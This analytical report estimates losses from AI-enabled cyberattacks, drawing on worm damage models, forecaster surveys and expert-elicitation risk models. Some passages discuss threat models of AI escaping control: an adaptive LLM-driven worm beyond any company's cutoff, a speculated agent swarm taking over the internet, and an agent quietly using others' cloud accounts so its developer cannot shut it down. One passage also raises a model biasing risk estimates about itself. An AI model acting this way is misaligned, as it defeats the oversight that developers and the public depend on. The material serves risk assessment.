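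Lloyd's mildest scenario has slightly more infections than the doubling model has after eight hours, but well under half the damage, because it puts the cost per computer at about $2,800 rather than $8,700. Lloyd's also keeps infections to tens of millions by assuming that a worm can infect only a limited share of any company's computers, 10 to 20% in most industries. That share may be too low, since NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. Halstead and Righetti also couldn't tell where some of Lloyd's inputs came from, including its estimate of how long businesses would be interrupted.

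One estimate is that a worst-case WannaCry or NotPetya would have cost about $100 billion in 2017. The corresponding range for a worm released today is $10 billion to $150 billion. In these estimates, 2017 is assumed to be close to the worst case because defenses have improved since. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and newer security software can detect when one machine suddenly starts contacting many others. The upper limit is rough, since Lloyd's worst scenario is above it.

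These estimates cover only worms that destroy data. Johansmeyer cites higher estimates from Lloyd's of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion for an attack that blacks out the northeastern United States, and $3.5 trillion over five years for an attack on the global financial system, but gives them little credence because there is so little data to extrapolate from. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust the exact numbers, but it doesn't rule out losses on that scale.

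### What agents could change

AI could help attackers avoid mistakes like WannaCry's kill switch. WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion, and its worst-case version could have cost about $100 billion, so avoiding such mistakes could multiply damage by roughly 25 to 100 times at most. For most attacks, the increase would be much smaller. Better code could also limit damage if the attacker wants to hit only one country or company. Some respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey worried more about unskilled attackers who aim badly and cause far more harm than they intended.

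AI could also increase the number of people able to attack. The survey suggests that there are about five top-tier cyber powers and 10 to 50 other capable states, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers. These counts are uncertain but usable. The effect on risk depends on how many of those hackers would release a destructive worm, which is much harder to estimate.

Worms already spread fast, so the damage is usually limited more by how many machines share the flaw a worm exploits than by its speed. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm infected 90% of its possible targets within ten minutes, but that was only about 75,000 machines.

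Agents might loosen that limit. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) demonstrates a prototype that works out a different attack for each machine it meets. It runs openly downloadable language models on the computers it has taken over, so no AI company can cut off its access. Patching a single flaw, which can halt an ordinary worm, wouldn't stop it. The researchers kept the prototype in an isolated virtual environment, according to Scientific American, so the experiment can't show how far such a worm would spread among real companies that were defending themselves. It would also need to infect machines powerful enough to run a language model, and many aren't. Nobody yet has a sound basis for estimating the cost of this threat, and the estimates of $100 billion to $150 billion don't include it.

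Patching is the easiest of these factors to measure. AI helps software makers find flaws and write patches, but much of the delay comes from customers, who still have to install them. Between 2008 and 2014, it took about 100 days for half of users to install a typical patch. Companies are faster now, at least in an emergency. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021, 80% of servers had the patch within 10 days and more than 92% within 23.

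At that pace, an attacker who strikes on the day a patch comes out will find five times as many unprotected servers as one who strikes on day 10, and more than twelve times as many as on day 23. AI makes the early attack more feasible because a patch reveals where the flaw is, and AI can help attackers exploit it sooner. In one test, Anthropic's Mythos model wrote working demonstrations for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. A worm would need considerably more than a working demonstration, but the time defenders have to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw is shrinking.

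Halstead and Righetti expect the release of a model with better hacking skills to raise the risk from worms for two weeks to three months, while users catch up on patches. After 6 to 12 months, defenders may start to benefit as developers replace older software with versions they have checked with AI. Whether defenders have the advantage in the long run depends on how much new software companies write and how many flaws AI keeps finding in programs already in use.

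## How likely do experts think a severe incident is?

Forecasters mostly put the chance of a very large cyberattack at about 5% to 14% a year. In one survey, the figure rose to 41% on the assumption that AI lets ordinary hackers do what only a few states can do now. None of these estimates exactly matches the risk of a severe incident caused by an AI agent. Most use thresholds of $10 billion or more instead of $1 billion, and some include attacks in which AI plays no part.

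### A survey about worms

Halstead and Righetti, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran the most detailed survey. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, answered in July and August 2025. In a second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters but only four experts answered. Participants could reconsider their views after Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign, but this wave covered only attackers' abilities and motives, so the main probabilities date from the summer of 2025.

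Respondents considered two scenarios for 2026. In one, AI had stopped improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that the best AI models enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to write what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite one infects a computer without the victim doing anything, gives the attacker remote administrator-level control, and works on more than 10 million machines. The WannaCry and NotPetya worms both used leaked exploits of this kind. Respondents broadly agreed with Halstead and Righetti that writing an elite exploit is much harder than the other steps in making such a worm.

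Without AI progress, the median expert gave about a 12% chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026, and the median superforecaster gave about 5%. With the new ability, these estimates rose to 41% and 15%. The median expert's estimate of the expected damage from all data-destroying worms that year rose from about $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion.

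The increase comes largely from the number of people who could attack. A quarter of individual professional hackers is 2,500 to 25,000 people by the survey's count, and respondents thought these hackers would show less restraint than the leading states. But the experts must have assumed that very few of them would manage to do this much damage. Going from 12% to 41% means about 0.4 more $10 billion worms a year on average, or one a year for every 6,000 or so newly capable hackers on the lower count and every 60,000 or so on the higher.

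Respondents also estimated the risk separately for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they gave the probability that it could launch a data-destroying worm and the probability that at least one of its members would want to. Multiplying the two gives *p*, the chance of an attack from that class, and the chance of at least one attack from any class is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅). Halstead and Righetti multiplied this by their own range for the damage, $1 billion to $150 billion. By this method, the new ability adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm.

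The experts, the superforecasters, and Halstead and Righetti mostly gave estimates of that total within a factor of ten of each other. They disagreed much more about where the danger would come from, especially how willing states are to release worms and how capable the middle tier of attackers is. Their agreement on the total is less reassuring than it looks, because their errors may be cancelling out.

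### Would safeguards help?

The 41% and 15% figures are for the least restricted kind of release, in which anyone can download the model and it refuses nothing. Halstead and Righetti also asked about two alternatives. In one, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, and protects it against attempts to get around those refusals. In the other, the public gets that restricted version for four months while Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security researchers use the full model to find and fix flaws. Anyone can then download the full model.

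The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. They thought refusals would stop mainly less skilled attackers. They expected that keeping the model on the developer's servers would help the developer spot suspicious use, though it would still struggle to tell criminals from legitimate researchers. Many respondents worried that a capable group would steal the model, strip out its safeguards and sell exploits to others.

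Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough. Most users of widely used software now install a patch well within that time, so the concern was more about how many flaws defenders would have to find, rank and fix first. Others argued that the eventual release would undo much of the benefit, since attackers could go on using the model for years. The strength of that objection depends on whether defenders would use the head start to fix the flaws the model can find, and whether the model would keep finding new ones. The survey can't show which is more likely. It also asked about early access for only seven organizations, whereas Anthropic initially gave its Mythos model to about 150 vetted organizations in 2026.

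### Forecasts of cyberattacks and of AI harm in general

Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for signs of global catastrophe, estimated the risk from cyberattacks of every kind. On April 20, shortly after Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release, Sempere (2026) reported their forecasts in *US seizes Iranian cargo ship, Iran-US peace talks uncertain, cyberattack estimates*. They gave a 14% chance (range 5% to 25%) that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year, and a 1.6% chance that one would cause the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to close at least 27% lower within ten trading days. A market fall is easier to check than a damage estimate, but it reflects investors' fears as well as losses.

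Sentinel's forecasters also estimated the size of cyberattack loss that had only a 5% chance of being exceeded within a year. Their combined estimate was $78 billion, and the median estimate was $100 billion.

Part of the basis for the 14% is doubtful. The forecasters cited MyDoom, Klez and SoBig as historical examples of $15 billion attacks, but the damage figures for these email worms may be ten or more times too high. NotPetya, the best-studied of the remaining cases, caused roughly $12 billion of damage in today's money, which is below the threshold. The forecasters may have had other good reasons for 14%, such as the hacking skills of new AI models, but the historical record supports it less than they seem to have thought.

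Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several anonymous rounds, see each other's reasons, and may revise their answers. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

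On average, experts estimated a 21% chance that deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks would lead to a catastrophic outcome by September 2030, assuming that companies and governments added no new safeguards. The 95% confidence interval, 15.1% to 27.5%, reflects only how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. The average estimate fell to 12% when experts assumed that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of these efforts short, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

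In a newer survey, conducted between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, both the experts and the superforecasters saw a 25% chance of it coming by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance by 2031 of roughly 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

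The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A hospital or power failure that an agent caused by accident would therefore count, but Saeri and colleagues' category excludes it.

### Why the figures differ

| Source and date | Who answered | What had to happen | Period and assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti, summer 2025 | Experts; superforecasters | One worm doing at least $10 billion in damage | 2026, AI stops improving | About 12%; about 5% |
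| Halstead and Righetti, summer 2025 | Experts; superforecasters | One worm doing at least $10 billion in damage | 2026, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers can write elite exploits | 41%; 15% |
| Halstead and Righetti, summer 2025 | Experts; superforecasters | $1 trillion to $10 trillion in total worm damage | 2026, AI stops improving | 0.095%; 0.1% |
| Sempere, April 2026 | Sentinel's forecasters | Any cyberattack doing over $15 billion in damage | One year | 14% |
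| Sempere, April 2026 | Sentinel's forecasters | Any cyberattack followed by a 27% market fall | One year | 1.6% |
| Saeri and colleagues, autumn 2025 | AI risk experts | Catastrophe from AI used in weapons or cyberattacks | Five years, no new safeguards | 21% |
| Saeri and colleagues, autumn 2025 | AI risk experts | Catastrophe from AI used in weapons or cyberattacks | Five years, pragmatic safeguards | 12% |
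| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Experts; superforecasters | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By the end of 2050 | 62%; 70% |

The 41% is the highest figure for a single year, but it assumes that hackers gain this ability before 2026. An overall forecast must also account for how likely that is. Suppose there had been a 20% chance of it, and that the 12% applied otherwise. The overall chance of a $10 billion worm would then be 0.2 × 41% + 0.8 × 12%, or about 18%.

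The estimates also cover different periods, so comparing them requires converting them to annual probabilities. If the chance is the same every year, a five-year probability of 21% corresponds to an annual probability of 1 − (1 − 0.21)^(1/5), or about 4.6%. The 12% with safeguards becomes about 2.5% a year, and the 62% by 2050 becomes about 4%. But a constant rate is a poor assumption when AI is improving quickly. If the risk doubled every year, the same 21% would mean less than 1% in the first year and about 11% in the fifth.

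The Delphi panel's estimate of 4.6% a year is close to the typical Sentinel forecaster's 5% chance of a $100 billion cyberattack, but mostly by coincidence, because the two figures cover different events. Sentinel's would include an Iranian attack carried out entirely by people. The Delphi figure covers only catastrophes in which someone uses AI, but it includes other weapons as well as cyberattacks, and the collapse of democratic institutions can count even without a large financial loss. Nobody asked the panel how much of the 21% comes from cyberattacks alone.

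Unintended damage by an agent would fall under another of Saeri and colleagues' categories, dangerous capabilities, to which the panel gave 21.5%. Adding that to the 21% would count some incidents twice, because both categories include people misusing AI for cyberattacks.

Saeri and colleagues' financial scale also has a gap between its "severe" level, which ends at $10 billion, and its "catastrophic" level, which begins at $100 billion. They had raised the upper threshold after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. An expert who expected an attack to cause a loss in the gap, such as $50 billion, had to round it up or down, and nobody knows which most of them did.

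Estimates also depend on who answers. The experts in the worm survey gave a probability almost three times as high as the superforecasters did. Saeri and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts on a subject often saw extreme outcomes as far more likely than superforecasters did. People who believe a danger is serious are more likely to study it and to volunteer for a survey about it, which would help explain the gap. Experts may also know things that general forecasters don't. But on the Forecasting Research Institute's question about AI-driven harm, the superforecasters gave the higher figure.

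### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of a much larger incident than most of these forecasts cover. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers should slow down so that safety work can catch up. Amodei cited the Hugging Face intrusion and predicted that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

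Many industry insiders also expect a major event within 6 to 12 months, according to an October Axios article republished in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). The executives planning for one think it will most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios that it doesn't consider inevitable. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the summer's incidents early warning shots.

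These warnings are hard to compare with the surveys. Amodei wrote about what a swarm could do, without estimating how likely that was. Axios didn't report how many insiders it had asked, how sure they were, or how much damage would make an event "major". Some of them might count a two-day bank outage. Insiders have information that outsiders lack, including experience with unreleased models. They also have interests at stake, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation that suits it.

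Several security professionals and computer scientists reject the idea of an internet takeover. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called it "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) that the most capable models need huge data centers, so there are few places where such a model could copy itself. He would worry more if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems.

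Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technology, thinks an agent could get around this by running on a cloud provider's computers. It might pay for them itself or use someone else's account without the owner noticing. Its developer would then be unable to switch it off. Aguirre's scenario needs only a few data centers, but the cloud provider could still shut the agent down if it found out.

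An AI could also run a botnet without copying itself to every machine, because each hijacked computer needs only a small program that waits for orders while the model runs elsewhere. Criminals have built large botnets this way without AI. Conficker infected about 10 million computers in 2008, though its makers never used it for a major attack. Thickstun's objection is therefore strong against an AI that spreads full copies of itself, but much weaker against one that controls ordinary computers remotely. Still, 10 million is a tiny share of the world's roughly two billion computers, and the internet consists of many separately run networks with different software and defenses. A takeover of the whole internet within a year seems much less likely than a botnet that does serious damage.

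Other critics dispute what the summer's incidents show. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blamed negligence for the Hugging Face intrusion. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told ETV Bharat that the agents did what their developers had trained them to do. These explanations are relevant to whether an AI will pursue goals of its own, but much less relevant to how much damage an agent might do.

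The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of scientists, found early signs of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control, but not at a level that would allow it to escape. The review came out in February, before Mythos and the summer's intrusions, so it can't show what the newest models can do. A cyberattack also doesn't have to involve a loss of control, so someone who completely rejects Amodei's scenario can still think that a criminal with an AI agent has a fair chance of causing a $1 billion loss next year.

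### How accurate are the forecasts?

Respondents to the worm survey estimated damage in two ways, so their answers can be checked against each other. Halstead and Righetti used the answers about a single worm causing at least $10 billion in damage to calculate an expected loss of $2.4 billion a year for the median expert and about $1 billion for the median superforecaster. They assumed that AI stopped improving and that such a worm would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. These losses are roughly in line with the historical average of about $1 billion a year. But when respondents assigned probabilities to different levels of total annual damage, the expected loss was $15 billion for the experts and $10 billion for the superforecasters.

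The roughly 0.1% probability that respondents gave to losses above $1 trillion can account for much of the gap. Halstead and Righetti think a worm today would do at most about $150 billion in damage, so on their view that probability should be close to zero. Respondents could adjust the calculated totals but left them high. Perhaps people struggle to express very small probabilities, and write 0.1% when 0.001% would be closer to what they believe.

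The relative increase may be more reliable than the totals, because someone who overstates the damage in 2026 both with and without the new ability can still get the ratio about right. Experts and superforecasters both thought the ability would multiply the chance of a $10 billion worm by 3 to 3.5. Multiplying the historical rate of about 6% a year by that factor gives roughly 20%. This is a reasonable middle estimate for the scenario, though the 6% is based on a single worm, NotPetya.

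The Delphi panel's answers also look high. Even with pragmatic safeguards, the experts gave each of the 24 risks in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Those risks include exposure to toxic content and uneven performance across groups of people. Without new safeguards, 18 of the risks reached at least 10%. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated. It does overstate the total, but the correlation would have to be very strong to bring the total down to the level of any single risk.

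Saeri and colleagues say that their panel's estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". But estimates about an order of magnitude apart, such as 21% and 2%, could justify very different precautions.

Forecasts of AI progress have erred in the other direction, by predicting advances too late. In the summer of 2025, Halstead and Righetti asked experts and superforecasters when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster 2029, according to the paper's summary; the main text gives 2032 and 2030. By April 2026, Anthropic had announced Mythos, which wrote working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti now say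 the forecasts appear too conservative.

The Mythos results don't strictly prove the forecasters wrong, because no single exploit Anthropic reported met every part of the definition. The closest was for FreeBSD, an operating system that runs on far fewer than 10 million machines. The work also relied on expert teams and large computing budgets, which a lone hacker wouldn't have. But Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable version of such a model, without safeguards, would meet the condition. If it would, the 41% and 15% estimates have become more relevant than the lower ones for a world without AI progress, several years earlier than the forecasters expected.

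Respondents probably overstated the most extreme losses, which raised the expected loss, and understated how soon attackers would get better tools, which lowered it, but these errors don't cancel exactly. The sample was also too small to support strong conclusions about experts in general. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the research, and the respondents had no chance to discuss their answers with each other.

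Most of these forecasts will never be scored. A conditional forecast can't be checked if its condition isn't met, and the forecasts that do resolve will be weak evidence of accuracy. Sentinel's one-year forecast ends on April 20, 2027. If no $15 billion attack has happened by then, that result will fit the group's 14% estimate, but it would fit 2% slightly better and 30% only somewhat worse. Forecasts of routine losses are easier to test. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, and to $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's next annual figures will show how close they came, but forecasting ordinary fraud takes a different skill from estimating the odds of an unprecedented attack.

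## How do risk models turn capability tests into expected losses?

Developers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, to measure what an AI model can do. A benchmark score doesn't measure expected harm. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles might add billions of dollars to the annual cost of cybercrime or almost nothing, depending on who uses it and against whom.

SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management, has made one of the leading attempts to estimate expected losses from capability test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers ask experts about the parts of an attack and calculate the total risk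 from the answers, rather than asking for the chance of a catastrophe directly.

### The six steps

The method starts with a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking. Murray and colleagues use lists that give about 560 combinations. They drop unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favor attacks that are already common or that AI seems likely to help with.

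They then split the expected annual loss into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each successful attack. Suppose 100 ransomware groups each attack 20 small firms a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs $500,000. That makes 2,000 attacks a year, of which 100 succeed, for an expected loss of $50 million.

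To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues break the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts what attackers do into 14 categories, such as getting in and moving between machines. They keep only the steps an attacker can't do without, so the chance of success is the product P(*s*₁) × P(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × P(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁), where each term after the first is the chance of completing a step given that the previous one worked. Five steps with a 55% chance each give a chance of success of about 5%.

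At this stage, the numbers are for attackers who get no real help from AI. Murray and colleagues took them from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, mostly from the years before criminals used AI widely. The data is sparse because attackers rarely describe their failures and victims often hide breaches. An expert reviewed each model. To check that a reviewer would catch mistakes, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three.

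The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model for grading. They kept Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty.

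Experts then link the benchmarks to the factors. For example, they estimate how many groups would attack if attackers had full use of an AI model and a particular task was the hardest it could reliably solve. Repeating the question for five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve of each factor against benchmark performance. The increase in a factor compared with a world without AI is called uplift.

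Suppose the experts estimate that an AI model would multiply the number of groups by 1.2, the attacks per group by 1.5, the chance of success by 1.4 and the damage per successful attack by 1.1. Then 120 groups would make 30 attacks each, 7% would succeed, and each success would cost $550,000. The annual loss would be about $139 million, 2.8 times the original, although no factor rose by more than half. Small gains also compound within an attack. Raising the chance of completing each of the five steps from 55% to 59% raises the overall chance of success from 5% to 7%.

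To see which factor contributes most, Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the multipliers, because these logarithms add up to the logarithm of the total multiplier. In this example, attacks per group account for 40% of the increase, the chance of success for 33%, the number of groups for 18% and the damage for 9%.

### Why the ranges have to be simulated

The last step, combining the experts' answers, needs care because the answers are ranges. For each factor, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. Multiplying the middle values can badly understate the expected loss.

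Go back to the world without AI, where each group averages one success a year. Suppose the number of groups is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 300, and the damage per success is equally likely to be $200,000, $500,000 or $2 million. If the two are unrelated, there are nine equally likely annual losses:

| | $200,000 per success | $500,000 per success | $2 million per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 groups | $10 million | $25 million | $100 million |
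| 100 groups | $20 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| 300 groups | $60 million | $150 million | $600 million |

Multiplying the medians gives $50 million. The median of the nine totals is $60 million, and their mean, which is the expected loss, is $135 million. Multiplying the two means would also give $135 million, but it wouldn't show the four-in-nine chance that the loss is $100 million or more. Multiplying the upper ends of the ranges overstates the loss, because if four unrelated factors each have a 5% chance of exceeding their upper bounds, all four will do so only about once in 160,000 cases.

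A real model has too many combinations to list, so a computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. If those are $100,000, $500,000 and $3 million, the mean is $850,000. Each run uses one randomly chosen expert's answers, so that a pessimist's high estimates for different factors stay in the same run.

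The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about the average annual loss, not how much losses vary from year to year. It is therefore not the exceedance curve an insurer would want, which gives the probability that a year's losses exceed a given amount. Producing that curve requires simulating how many incidents happen in a year and how large each one is, as *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) proposes for individual organizations.

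### What the nine models found

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small firms. The team approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others in a workshop led by superforecasters, and then made them again. Repeating this for the other eight attacks would have taken too long, so the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make those estimates in the roles of five security experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

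Murray and colleagues compared a world without AI with two levels of AI ability. One was the best AI of October 2025, which could solve about 55% of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5% of those in BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both.

| Attack | Attackers' level (1 = hobbyists, 5 = leading states) | Expected loss with the best AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
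| Phishing and email payment fraud | 1 | Largest increase |
| Data theft with bought passwords | 2 | Increase |
| Stealing and selling login details | 2 | Increase |
| Flooding a service with traffic | 3 | Increase |
| Ransomware against small firms | 3 | Increase |
| Ransomware against large firms | 3 | Decrease |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Increase |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Increase |
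| Espionage | 5 | Decrease |

Expected losses were even higher with the hypothetical model. No single factor explained the increases in every case, though the number of attacks per attacker was never the main one. The simulated experts reasoned that launching more attacks raises the risk of getting caught and needs infrastructure that many groups lack. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

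The two decreases are probably partly an artifact. The simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones they started from, which by itself lowers the mean. If the damage range shrinks from $100,000–$3 million to $300,000–$900,000, with $500,000 still the most likely value, the mean falls from $850,000 to $533,000.

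The large increase for phishing is also poorly supported, since neither benchmark tests whether an AI model can deceive people. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact numbers for decisions. They think the risk models are more useful for comparisons, such as judging which stage of an attack defenders should work on first.

### Can language models stand in for experts?

Both groups estimated the small-firm ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply. If the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of about 37. The human experts expected a much larger increase in the total loss than the simulated experts did, in some cases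 by more than a factor of ten. If the human experts were right, the other eight models may understate the effect of AI.

Some of the humans also gave odd estimates. One estimated a third of the no-AI figure, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated experts on a question with known answers. They hid one AI agent's benchmark score and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' scores. When GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulated the experts, the correlation between estimated and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98 across three cybersecurity benchmarks, and the average error was about five percentage points. When Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the good results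 came from relevant knowledge rather than from patterns in the numbers. But predicting how one AI agent compares with others is much easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones. In an earlier pilot, described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had asked two groups of specialists how likely attackers would be to develop malware successfully with AI help. The two groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one group's by only 5 points. This is a good result for GPT-5.1, but the specialists it is supposed to match agreed little with each other.

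One disagreement between the simulated and human experts came from the wording of a question. According to the information provided for the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay hand over $550,000. The question was about the amount paid, but most of the simulated experts started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who paid nothing. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. Finding and fixing such a problem is quick with a language model, but reconvening a human panel can take months.

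The simulated experts' uncertainty ranges are the least reliable part of their answers. In the tests with known answers, these ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also found that language models were severely overconfident and that more reasoning effort did not consistently help.

Simulated experts running on the same language model agree even more closely after reading a summary of one another's views. The average gap between them shrank from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, while the gap between different language models barely changed, from 4.8 to 4.4. Agreement among five personas may only reflect the model they share, so the disagreement between models is a better guide to the real uncertainty.

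Circularity is also a problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that the AI systems making the estimates are of the same kind as the systems being assessed. A more capable model might recognize what its answers are for and bias them.

### When one flaw hits thousands of victims

The nine scenarios describe attacks that happen often and separately, and none is a worm like NotPetya. A model built on such scenarios will almost never produce a severe incident, however good its inputs are.

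In the invented example, 2,000 separate attacks each have a 5% chance of success, so nearly every year has between 80 and 120 successes and a loss of $40 million to $60 million. The loss would reach $1 billion only if all 2,000 attacks succeeded.

Now suppose that 10,000 firms use the same remote-access program, and that each year there is a 1% chance that someone exploits a flaw in it at every firm before a patch can be installed. At $500,000 per victim, that event would cost $5 billion. It adds $50 million a year to the expected loss, as much as all the ordinary attacks together. But the event would not occur in about 99 years out of 100, and a model fitted only to those years would miss half the expected loss.

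A model of events in which attackers exploit one flaw across many organizations would count those events rather than individual attacks, and estimate how many victims each event reaches. It would require data on how many organizations depend on the same product, how likely attackers are to find a serious flaw before the maker does, and how quickly users install patches. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that AI could create systemic risk if it finds flaws faster than organizations can fix them. A simulation should draw the patching speed once per event and apply it to every victim, because they all face the same flaw at the same time.

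Murray and colleagues model damage with a distribution that has a fixed maximum, so no simulated loss can exceed it. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* uses a log-normal distribution, which has no maximum, but its tail is still too thin for the most extreme cyber losses. Murray and colleagues recommend modeling tail risks separately and acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss rather than the expected value.

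### Moving targets

The nine models assume that attackers get better tools while defenders change nothing. In the invented example, if better defenses brought an attack's chance of success back down from 7% to 5%, the loss with AI would be $99 million instead of $139 million. Murray and colleagues reply that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that later versions can include defenses. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) partly support this, finding that advanced AI strengthens both sides but that the costs may favor attackers. The models should still include defense, even if an advantage for attackers is a reason to expect losses to rise.

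*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) instead uses a network of causes and effects, with defenses among the causes, to judge whether a threat has crossed a level that should trigger action. This kind of network can't directly represent a loop, such as attackers adapting to a new defense and defenders adapting in turn.

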